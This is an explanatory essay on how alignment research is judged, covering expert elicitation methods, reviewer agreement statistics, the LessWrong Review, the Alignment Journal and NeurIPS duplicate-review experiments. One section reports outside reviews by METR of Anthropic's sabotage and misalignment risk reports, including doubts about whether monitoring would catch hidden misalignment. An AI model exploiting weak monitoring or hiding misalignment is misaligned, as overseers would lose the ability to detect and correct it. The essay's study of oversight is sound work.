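# Structured expert elicitation for judging the quality of alignment research

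## What is being scored, and what makes an elicitation structured?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. It produces papers, blog posts, proofs, safety reports and research agendas (programmes of related work valued mostly for what people expect them to achieve). Deciding which of these alignment outputs to publish, fund or rely on usually means asking other experts. In structured expert elicitation, experts follow a fixed procedure. They answer a precise question independently and state their uncertainty, and their answers are combined using a set rule. Ecologists, biosecurity analysts and public health officials use such procedures where data are scarce.

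A reviewer for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, might receive two alignment submissions. One is an interpretability paper, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. It reports that a certain pattern of internal activity appears whenever a language model gives deceptive answers. The other sets out a theoretical agenda, with a mathematical definition of an agent that accepts correction, one theorem about such agents and a list of open problems. Under the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines, the reviewer rates both on the same form for quality, clarity, significance and originality, but has to interpret those criteria differently for each type of contribution. A theory paper needs sound proofs but does not need experiments. A "concept and feasibility" paper may have a scope too large for any single paper to validate, but it has to meet a higher standard for significance.

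Suppose two submissions receive the same overall score. The score could reflect whether the claims are correct, how much the work adds to what researchers understand, or how much it reduces the chance of a dangerous failure of advanced AI. Nobody can tell from the score alone which of these the reviewer was judging.

### Correctness, understanding and risk

Correctness is the easiest of these to check, but checking it is harder than it sounds. Another mathematician can work through the theorem in days or weeks, and another team can rerun the interpretability experiment if the code and data are available. A reviewer on a conference timetable will do neither in full, and NeurIPS expects reviewers of theory to examine the core arguments, not every line. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) classified ten common criteria from thirteen sets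 of review guidelines by whether reliable evidence exists at the time of the decision. They rated only completeness of reporting as relatively reliable. They rated technical soundness "limited" because deeper errors may stay hidden until later scrutiny. The agenda raises a further difficulty because much of it consists of plans, which are neither true nor false.

Novelty and significance fall into Wang and colleagues' lowest class, where no reliable ground truth exists when reviewers decide. Other researchers eventually check whether work adds understanding, by building on it or ignoring it, but this takes years and they can all be wrong together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that 19th-century physicists widely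 accepted without good evidence. It took Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 to dislodge it. Some journals avoid the problem by leaving significance out of the decision. Under the *Acceptance Criteria* of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), reviewers consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would find the clearly presented results interesting. The journal leaves more speculative assertions of impact to separate certifications. The new Alignment Journal does include value among its criteria, alongside correctness and insight, but defines it as whether some alignment researchers ought to read the paper now.

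That leaves risk, which is the reason the field exists and which nobody can check directly. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers cannot safely test an advanced system by putting it where it could do serious harm. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as tests of honesty or results on weaker and safer models, and somebody must then judge how much we can learn about the advanced system from a good result on the proxy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, addresses ten known alignment failures that can be measured with benchmarks or automated audits. The paper acknowledges that these evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in deployment, and that it did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Even a decade without a catastrophe would not settle the value of one paper, since nobody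 would know what would have happened without that paper.

Bowkis and colleagues call judgements like these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They include choosing which research directions to pursue, which is more or less what a reviewer does when scoring an agenda.

### How to measure the judges

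Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same work agree, and validity is how far a judgement tracks the quality it ought to measure. Judgements can be highly reliable but have little validity. For example, reviewers who all admire long proofs will agree about which papers are good, but their scores may have nothing to do with reducing risk.

Noise is random error that makes scores unreliable. For example, one reviewer may be too generous to a paper and another too harsh, for reasons unrelated to the paper. Bias is error in a consistent direction, as when reviewers as a group mark down work from an unfamiliar school. Averaging more reviewers' scores reduces the noise but not any bias the reviewers share.

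The usual measure of agreement is the correlation between two judges, written r. When both score the same batch of papers, r is 1 if their scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if one judge's scores give no linear guide to the other's. A simple model makes the values in between easier to interpret. Let each score be the sum of T, which is whatever both judges respond to in the paper, and E, an error peculiar to the judge. If the errors are independent and equally large, then

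r = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

where "var" is the variance, a measure of spread. For journal reviewing, a 2010 meta-analysis that Malički and Mehmani (2023), in *Structured Peer Review*, cite put agreement between reviewers at 0.34. Read through this model, about a third of the variance in one reviewer's scores comes from the papers and two thirds from the reviewer. Review noise, the spread among reviewers of one paper relative to the spread between papers, is then 0.66/0.34, or roughly 1.9 in units of variance. The same arithmetic puts a ceiling on validity. A single score cannot correlate with true quality more strongly than the square root of r, here about 0.58.

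Two judges can agree perfectly as measured by r even if one gives every paper one point less than the other, and that difference may decide which papers get in. A high r also does not prove validity, because T contains everything both judges respond to, including shared prejudices.

When judges state probabilities, one can also check their calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated judge gives many claims a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them turn out to be true. Calibration alone is not enough, because a judge can achieve it by giving every claim the average success rate, which doesn't help tell true claims from false ones.

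The Brier score captures both qualities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over many forecasts, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a replication succeeds, a forecaster who gave it 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and one who gave it 0.6 scores 0.16. If it fails, they score 0.81 and 0.36, so the more confident forecaster gets a larger penalty for being wrong. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

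A forecaster who always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. The Center for Open Science used this score as the baseline in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a competition launched in 2025 for automated forecasts of whether published findings will replicate. No model beat the baseline in the first round, and nearly all did in the second.

### The parts of an elicitation

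*Resources — SMART preprints* (repliCATS, 2024) gives instructions for groups that assess research papers using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate).

A structured elicitation starts with a defined question, because reviewers would interpret a question like "Is this finding reliable?" in different ways. Participants in repliCATS estimate the probability that an independent close replication would give consistent results, meaning a statistically significant effect at the 0.05 level, in the same direction as the original and with the same statistical technique. The organisers also have to select the experts, preferably people whose backgrounds differ enough that they will make different mistakes.

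Each participant then reads the paper alone and answers before seeing anyone else's estimate. If the first answers are not independent, the organiser effectively has fewer judges. Participants also state their uncertainty. They first give reasons the claim might fail and the lowest plausible probability that it holds, then reasons it might hold and the highest plausible probability, and finally a best estimate. Evaluators for The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* do something similar when they rank a paper as a percentile against comparable recent research and give a 90 per cent credible interval, a range they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the right value.

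Participants then see one another's estimates and comments under screen names. A facilitator steers the discussion towards the questions on which they differ most, to find out why they differ. Participants don't have to agree, and each submits a revised estimate.

The last step is aggregation. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, distinguish mathematical aggregation, in which a formula combines the individual answers, from behavioural aggregation, in which the group talks until it agrees on one. They prefer a formula because it puts no pressure on dissenters. Different formulas can give different results. If five experts answer 0.10, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.70, the mean is 0.55 but the median is 0.65, because the median ignores how far the lone sceptic is from the rest. Whether the median is the better choice depends on whether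 the sceptic has noticed something the others missed. A weighted mean counts some experts' answers more than others', which requires a defensible way of setting the weights. Experts' confidence is a poor basis for them, since Wintle, Mody and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, note that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average.

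Four methods of collecting expert judgement contain these parts in different measure.

- In peer review, an editor or conference chair picks a few experts, who read the paper separately, write comments and recommend a decision. The editor then weighs their opinions, generally without probabilities and without a stated rule.
- Members of a Delphi panel give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and estimate again. IDEA belongs to this family.
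- In a calibrated survey, experts state probabilities or ranges, and some of the items are seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. The seed questions reveal whose stated confidence deserves trust, and in the method of the risk analyst Roger Cooke they set the weights.
- Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so that one can read the price as a probability. The market needs a resolution criterion, a rule that settles whether the event happened, and without one there is nothing to trade.

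### The case for rebuilding peer review

Ordinary peer review lacks most of the features described above, and Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* that journals should add them. They cite studies in which reviewers overlooked methodological flaws and statistical errors and often agreed barely more than chance would predict. They recommend that editors recruit reviewers with diverse backgrounds, stop treating status as proof of expertise, and ask for numerical answers with intervals as well as comments. Reviewers should also discuss their reasons, with their judgements kept anonymous during the discussion. These changes need not require more reviewers, since most structured elicitations use between three and seven experts and a survey of 142 journals found an average of about 3.5 reviews per paper.

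Much of the argument assumes that editors cannot tell in advance who the best judges are. If they could, they might do better to find the best judge and skip the procedure. Marcoci and colleagues report mixed results on whether the conventional marks of expertise are associated with better calibration, more reliable judgement or less overconfidence. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011), which they cite and which shares three authors with their paper, tested this directly in six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do, from 0 to 10, then answered between five and ten factual questions from their own area. Self-ratings and peer ratings matched closely, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.94, even where people had heard only a brief introduction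 from one another.

Their agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Correlations between peer rating and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant. A negative correlation means that more highly rated people were closer to the truth. The groups' average answers after discussion were about as accurate as those of the most highly regarded member, or more accurate.

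This is good evidence against relying on reputation, but it does not show that reputation is worthless. Nine of the twelve correlations were negative, meaning that higher status went with better performance, and the workshops had only 13 to 25 people each. With twenty people, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant, so a modest advantage for well-regarded experts could easily have gone undetected. Later results are similar. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people questions about the Great Barrier Reef. They found no clear difference in performance by age, title or affiliation, but some evidence that people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci,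 Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) found that groups of beginners correctly classified 69 per cent of the claims and more experienced groups 61 per cent, but the comparison rested on 29 replications and the difference was not significant.

The evidence for structure in the 2022 argument comes from other settings, and Marcoci and colleagues say that whether peer review would improve in the same way is an open empirical question. They also expect practical problems, since authors revise and resubmit, which may require more than the usual two rounds, and reviewers in distant time zones would have to meet.

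Malički and Mehmani's pilot at 23 Elsevier journals tested one part of the proposal. Reviewers of 107 manuscripts answered a set list of questions, and according to Future Campus' *Room for new in peer review* (2024) they agreed on the final recommendation 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent normally at the publisher's journals. The trial was not randomised, so differences in the manuscripts or reviewers may account for some of the gain. Eight of the nine questions were open-ended and the other was yes-or-no, so reviewers gave no probabilities to aggregate. Higher agreement is a gain in reliability, but the pilot could not test accuracy because it had no independent measure of which manuscripts were sound.

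The gap is wider for alignment research. Forecasts of replication can be scored because somebody eventually repeats the study, and a panel could forecast whether the interpretability paper's main result will replicate. There is no comparable way to score judgements of whether the theoretical agenda lowers risk. Bowkis and colleagues mention Delphi among the ways to improve human judgement of alignment research, but expect such measures to fall short because they think human judgement is itself too limited. They suggest that researchers could test this by taking tasks that a specialist can mark with confidence and a non-specialist cannot, giving them to non-specialists under different review procedures, and comparing the verdicts with the specialist's.

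## Who reviews alignment research now, and what do they check?

Much alignment research never reaches a conference reviewer. A collection of the field's writing from 2022 held 707 full-length papers from the main preprint server, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites. A post is usually less work than a paper, so these counts overstate the share of research that appears outside papers. Still, readers have to find out where a result appeared before they can tell whether an expert has checked it.

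Machine-learning conferences have the most formal review process. The organisers assign each paper to a few reviewers, many of whom have submitted papers themselves, and the reviewers score it on a form like the one NeurIPS uses. Readers learn whether the paper was accepted and, at conferences that use the OpenReview website, can usually read a short justification too. Organisers have tested how consistently conferences choose papers by sending the same papers to two committees.

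A paper's acceptance may be weak evidence that its long proofs are correct. Algorithmic Learning Theory, a conference on the theory of machine learning, requires authors to include all their proofs and sets no page limit, but its *Submission instructions* don't require reviewers to read past the first 12 pages. It could accept a paper about agents that accept correction even if nobody had checked the theorem in the appendix.

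Conferences also suit some alignment research better than others. In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi proposed a dedicated journal in *The case for a journal of AI alignment*. One commenter replied that conferences were improving. By the commenter's account, they had accepted about ten safety papers in the previous year, and reviewers were, on average, neutral or mildly sympathetic. But the commenter thought it very hard to publish work like logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

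Workshops are smaller and accept more unfinished or unusual work. The organisers or other participants review submissions, usually to a lower standard, and authors can often publish a later version elsewhere. Readers generally see the paper and know that the workshop accepted it.

Preprints are published without a reviewer's assessment. Many authors first ask colleagues for comments, in shared documents that outsiders cannot open. Shimi wrote that this was the only real peer review by knowledgeable people that conceptual alignment work received, and that readers could at best infer it from the names in the acknowledgements. Reports that AI companies publish themselves also lack a reviewer's assessment unless the company brings in an outside reviewer.

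### The Alignment Forum and the LessWrong Review

The Alignment Forum launched under that name on 29 October 2018. In an Effective Altruism Forum entry about the site, Pablo (2022) quotes its founders as saying that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that the internet had changed that choice.

Forum members judge posts by commenting and voting. They have no review form or agreed criteria, so a high score could mean that voters found a post correct, useful or just enjoyable. Readers can't tell whether any voters checked the argument. Timing also affects who comments. One researcher, responding to Shimi's proposal, described going months without reading the forum and then having little motivation to comment on a two-month-old post.

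Voters are not a cross-section of the field either. In a discussion around 2020, one researcher counted two active forum participants from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and one each from the much larger safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. The count is old, but it shows how a forum score can reflect the views of one part of the field.

LessWrong, a larger discussion site that also carries Alignment Forum posts, reviews its old posts every year. In late 2022, for example, members looked back at posts from 2021, and the 88 alignment posts they nominated went through three stages:

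1. Members cast preliminary votes, which were not binding but helped reviewers decide which posts deserved attention first.
2. Anyone who wanted to assess a post clicked a "Review" button at the top of it and published a review there.
3. Members voted again to produce the final ranking.

Readers can see the reviews and the ranking, and prediction markets now forecast which posts will finish near the top. Because the reviewers wait a year or more, they can see whether anyone has used the idea or found a flaw in it, which conference reviewers have to guess.

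The reviews vary widely in depth. One reviewer reported spending about eight hours on an interpretability post and the paper behind it, half of that rereading the paper and earlier work, and warned that the subject was outside their specialism. Authors can also review their own posts, and one wrote mainly that the post had helped them think through their career.

It is also unclear what the votes measure. In the first Review, of posts from 2018, members cast a single vote that covered every consideration, including whether a post belonged in a printed collection. One voter later explained that they had considered an essay only mediocre but had marked it down heavily because of what they knew about its author. An organiser replied that the rules allowed this, and hoped to separate truth, usefulness and effects on reputation in future. Votes like these may measure quite well what the community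 wants to endorse, but they are poor evidence of whether an argument is correct.

### Early attempts at peer review

Shimi's journal would have had an editor from each large alignment organisation, along with some independent researchers. Authors would have had to explain how their work helped align AI, and at least one reviewer would have come from a different part of the field. Shimi wanted signed, public reviews, arguing that people in such a small field could guess who had written them anyway.

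Several commenters thought the journal would have too little prestige to be useful. One had heard safety researchers dismiss papers in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence as "probably not worth reading". Others worried that a separate journal would isolate alignment from mainstream machine learning and not help its authors' academic careers. Shimi answered that careers in computer science depend on conferences, so the journal could publish extended versions of conference papers. One of the sceptics found this mostly convincing. Another opposed the plan for now but expected a stronger case in one and a half to three years, when conferences might be rejecting more good papers and more alignment researchers would be professors.

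In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021), Shimi then announced a smaller, unofficial project with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret to review Alignment Forum posts in depth. They planned to ask authors and readers how useful the reviews were and eventually to write guidelines for an official process.

The replies raised the question of whether a research agenda can be reviewed at all. Shimi doubted it, because only the research underneath the agenda seemed open to review. Collman saw no reason to exclude agendas, particularly those that relied on specific assumptions a reviewer could examine early. But he thought reviewers should treat them differently from technical results, and he worried that review might push researchers towards directions that are clear and easy to justify. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, wanted authors to be able to request a hostile review once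 they were confident in an idea. For his own posts, he would have accepted "true but not useful" as a valid objection.

*Reviews for the Alignment Forum* collects reviews by Shimi, Collman and Perret, including one of a post on how much computing power transformative AI might need. The forum had not set up an official review process by late 2022. One of its administrators was reluctant to create one while the field had so few shared standards of quality, and suggested using the LessWrong Review in the meantime.

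Some researchers expected little from that either. One predicted that reviewers would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing and say little about the details, where a review would have helped. The same researcher thought typical commenters on the two sites didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine-learning paper. Someone replied that reviewers don't need to be better than authors to catch their errors, as long as they make different ones. The first researcher accepted the point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. This seems right for technical work, because a reviewer who can't follow an experiment won't notice its author's mistakes, even if the reviewer would make different ones.

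In the discussion around 2020, an organiser of the LessWrong Review also worried that ranking alignment research would amount to sorting it by prestige, with more serious consequences than ranking essays. The organiser suggested qualitative questions and lists in random order instead. The researcher who had counted the forum's participants was more concerned about rival schools of thought. If two schools don't understand why each other's work might be useful, their ratings of that work will have little to do with its usefulness, but newcomers may believe the ratings anyway.

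### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal grew out of ILIAD, a conference on the mathematical side of alignment that about 120 people attended in Berkeley in 2024. In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the organisers acknowledged problems with the first issue of the conference's proceedings, which contained nine papers and took more than eight months. They had randomly assigned each submitter two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and the organisers struggled to apply a consistent standard.

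The organisers changed the process for ODYSSEY, the second conference, in August 2025. A useful review earned $200 and an excellent one $400, with $100 more for the reviewer who wrote a public summary of the paper. With an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each and one summary, each paper cost roughly $850. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. The organisers could not tell how much of the early speed was due to the money and how much to the conference deadline. They had expected authors and reviewers to argue over the summaries, but there was very little argument. When they reported these results, they had neither paid the reviewers nor surveyed them about the payments. The trial showed that paid review is workable at a modest price, but it did not test whether paid review produces better decisions.

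The journal's founders proposed higher payments. The base payment would be $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices, and would double for an excellent review. Reviewers would earn another $100 for each week they finished before the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the summary. For example, suppose a reviewer wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper in two weeks, along with the summary. The base payment of $100 + 20 × $20 = $500 would double to $1,000, and the $200 speed bonus and $300 for the summary would bring the total to $1,500. An ordinary review of the same paper, one week early and without a summary, would earn $600.

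The founders considered about $3,000 per paper reasonable and described the payment schedule as an experiment. They also listed several ways it could go wrong. Editors decide which reviews are excellent and might favour people they know. Paying by the page could lead editors with a tight budget to prefer short papers. Some government employees and foreign students cannot accept the money, though they could direct it to a charity.

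The journal publicly lists papers under review and lets researchers nominate themselves as reviewers, to avoid repeating the mismatches of the first ILIAD issue. Authors can also suggest reviewers, but editors plan to invite at most one of them.

Each published paper carries a reviewer's summary beside the authors' abstract. Reviewers for the ODYSSEY version were asked to write 150 to 500 words on specific strengths and weaknesses, without an overall verdict. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, for instance, submitted a paper on when large random neural networks behave like random functions. Their reviewer called the main result a "fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. The authors had not mentioned this in their abstract. Authors need not endorse the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they cannot get the reviewers or editors to change it, so a sufficiently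 damaging summary might never appear.

Under the founders' proposed confidentiality rules, reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors don't know who the reviewers are during the review. The discussion stays private. If the paper is accepted, the journal names the reviewers by default, although editors can make exceptions. If it is rejected, the reviewers stay anonymous and the authors may publish the exchange. Readers would therefore see few of the reasons for rejections, which they would need to judge whether the journal turns away good work.

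Eight senior editors have authority over scholarly decisions. One of them usually recruits an action editor to run a paper's review, and the full board hears appeals. Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations. A separate advisory board of seven includes people who may hear complaints against editors. Philanthropic funds pay most of the costs.

The three criteria are stricter than their names suggest. Correctness requires authors to give caveats due prominence, in the abstract if necessary, and empirical claims are less credible if they would be hard to reproduce. Insight means a better principled understanding of intelligent systems, so a higher benchmark score is not enough. A paper's main claim should matter independently of the particular model, dataset or benchmark it used. Value depends on whether some alignment researchers ought to read the paper now. The criteria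 do not require reviewers to estimate how much a paper reduces the risk from advanced AI.

Editors decline some kinds of paper without sending them to reviewers:

- interpretability findings with no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of what models can do, or tend to do, that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance
- papers that mainly present a benchmark or dataset
- training techniques without a principled basis that authors judge mainly by performance
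- attacks and defences that do not engage with theory
- agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys that do little to synthesise the work they cover.

Under these rules, the journal would treat the two NeurIPS submissions described earlier differently. It would probably return the interpretability paper unless its authors added an argument about what a pattern of internal activity can prove. The theoretical agenda would have a better chance of reaching reviewers because it includes a theorem. The journal offers conceptual work a kind of review it lacked, but leaves much of the field's empirical research to the conferences.

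The Alignment Journal began by inviting selected authors and opened to all submissions in October 2026. Its home page lists four papers under review, with three of their nine reviewer places filled. Authors and reviewers may use language models but remain responsible for what they submit. The journal has not yet published evidence on the reliability of its decisions. Its founders have promised to release aggregated data, but with two or three reviewers per paper, they will need many papers to estimate agreement between reviewers with any precision.

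### Outside review of company safety reports

AI companies also publish reports arguing that the risk from their own models is low. These reports can matter more than conference papers because they concern systems already in use, but the company largely decides who reviews them and what the reviewers can see. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a trial report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with reviews by its own staff and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for more evidence, which led to several revisions of both the report and METR's review.

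The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument into eight claims, many of them with a likelihood in words. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive form of misalignment that nobody has noticed. A reviewer can accept some of these claims and reject others, which is harder to do with a single overall score.

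In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept their conclusions.

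Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capabilities will stop being reassuring as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

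METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier section on automated research and development, in the February 2026 report, and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported the section's conclusion. METR then prepared an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, when it reviewed the August report's section on the same subject. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping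 other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

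## Would a second panel of reviewers reach the same verdict?

METR's warning about a second team applies to any review. The direct way to test it is to give the same work to two panels that don't know about each other, as NeurIPS has done twice.

In 2014 the conference's two programme chairs picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random to be reviewed by two separate committees. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, but divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions, by hand so that each committee covered the necessary subjects. Each committee put every selected paper through the whole process, and the paper's authors replied to each set of reviews separately. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101.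 The committees disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9 per cent.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how they recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers for each selected paper, then randomly divided them between the original and a copy. The committees did not know about the experiment, and authors learned of it just before the first reviews arrived. Of the 882 papers still under review at that point, the two committees disagreed on 203, or 23.0 per cent. Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the same average rate, would have disagreed on 35.1 per cent.

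### Why half the accepted papers would change

Before the 2014 results came out, one chair guessed that the committees would disagree on 25 per cent of the papers and the other guessed 20 per cent. The median guess in a public forecast was about 30 per cent. The result was in line with these guesses, but it still surprised people because it implied that a rerun would replace about half the papers at the conference.

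The split rate sounds low because it counts every submission, and both committees reject most submissions. In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with 99 in common. Of these 401 acceptances, 203 went to papers that the other committee turned down, which is 50.6 per cent. In general, if the committees split on a share d of all papers and accept a share a on average, a rerun would replace

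d / (2a)

of the accepted list. The 2 is there because each committee accepts, on average, half of the papers they split on. For 2021 this gives 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or about 0.51. A conference with the same split rate that accepted half its submissions would replace only 23 per cent of its list.

Random committees would have replaced 77 per cent of the accepted papers, so the reviewers did much better than chance. Rejections were more stable than acceptances, as a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9 per cent chance of acceptance by the other. In 2014, 49.4 per cent of accepted papers would have been replaced, but that figure rests on only 40-odd acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would confirm between about 38 and just over 60 per cent of acceptances.

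Many of the splits were close calls. Area chairs in 2021 had noted which of their decisions could easily go one step up or down, and counting these near misses as agreement lowers the split rate to 16.0 per cent. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the chairs of the 203 disputed papers the other committee's reviews and received comments on 99 of the papers. In 48 per cent of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45 per cent, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7 per cent, the chair thought the other committee had been right.

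Other splits are harder to excuse because one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. A missed error matters more than a difference in taste to an alignment researcher who plans to build on a theorem, but the accept-or-reject figures don't separate the two.

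Agreement was worse on which papers deserved talks or other special attention. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Agreement was also poor on harm, the closest topic to risk on the review form. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the committees flagged 23 and 22 papers, again with three in common.

A flaw in the 2021 design may have exaggerated the disagreement. Authors received both sets of reviews, and some put more work into answering the more favourable set. For 50 papers, they answered only the reviews of the higher-scoring copy, although just two of those papers were accepted.

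### Has reviewing become less reliable?

Annual submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold after the first experiment, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become noisier. NeurIPS has not published a third experiment. Estimates for later years use public ratings from ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. Two analyses from 2026 fit models to those ratings, and their results seem to conflict.

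*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates how strongly two reviewers' ratings of the same paper correlate, using first-round ratings, which reviewers give before the authors reply. The estimated correlation falls every year, from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027.

They then simulate a conference that accepts the top 32 per cent of papers by average rating, and run it again with fresh reviewers. The second run accepts 56 per cent of the same papers with the 2023 figures and 47 per cent with the 2027 figures. A paper in the top tenth, judged by the part of the ratings that reviewers share, has a 13 per cent risk of rejection with the 2023 figures and 25 per cent with the 2027 figures. The 47 per cent is similar to the NeurIPS result but indicates worse agreement, because a conference that accepts a larger share of papers should accept more of the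 same ones twice by chance. When the simulated conference accepts 25 per cent of papers, only 40 per cent of those are accepted again.

Careless reviewing does not seem to explain the fall through 2025, because reviewers of the same paper differed slightly less in 2025 than in 2023, with a variance of 2.05 rating points squared against 2.27. The variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, so the same amount of disagreement among reviewers changes the papers' order more. Clear accepts fell from 12.0 to 7.8 per cent of ratings. Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell whether the new submissions were more middling or reviewers had become reluctant to give high ratings.

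Between 2026 and 2027, the share of the accepted list that belongs in the top 32 per cent fell by a further 5.4 percentage points. ICLR had 40,458 rated papers in 2027, more than twice as many as in 2026. It also switched from six rating levels to four, and the number of reviews per paper fell from about four to about three. As a result, about a fifth of the simulated papers have an average rating exactly at the cutoff. In the simulation, noisier ratings account for 0.7 points of the drop, and the coarser scale and missing reviews account for the rest. The ratings date from 6 November 2026, so late reviews could reverse some of the drop.

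Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, uses final ratings from 2017 to 2025 to simulate two committees for each year. The committees disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no robust trend. With only nine yearly figures, however, Huang's test could not reliably detect a rise of less than about 0.6 percentage points a year. Huang also tried the method on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. With four reviewers per committee, the simulation predicted disagreement on 21.9 per cent of papers that reached a decision, but the real committees had disagreed on 26.6 per cent. The method therefore probably makes reviewing look more consistent than it is.

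The two analyses appear to disagree mostly because they use ratings from different rounds. When Arbuzov and colleagues fit their own model to final ratings, they find no trend through 2025 either. Reviewers revise their ratings after reading the authors' reply and one another's reviews, nearly always upwards. Among 2025 papers that authors did not withdraw, reviewers raised 30 per cent of ratings and lowered 1.5 per cent, and low outlying ratings were the most likely to rise. The correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 before revision to 0.33 after.

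Reviewers may agree more after discussion because they learned something or because some of them gave way to colleagues. Agreement between separate committees is a better test, and NeurIPS measured it in 2021. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so any gain in agreement within a committee hardly carried over to agreement between them.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a pessimistic case, in which ratings changed the way real reviewers' ratings had, but each change depended only on where the ratings started and not on any new information about the paper. In the 2025 version, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32 per cent fell from 61.3 to 57.7 per cent. This shows that reviewers can agree more while choosing worse papers, although the simulation leaves out by design the benefit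 of real replies, which can correct a reviewer's mistake.

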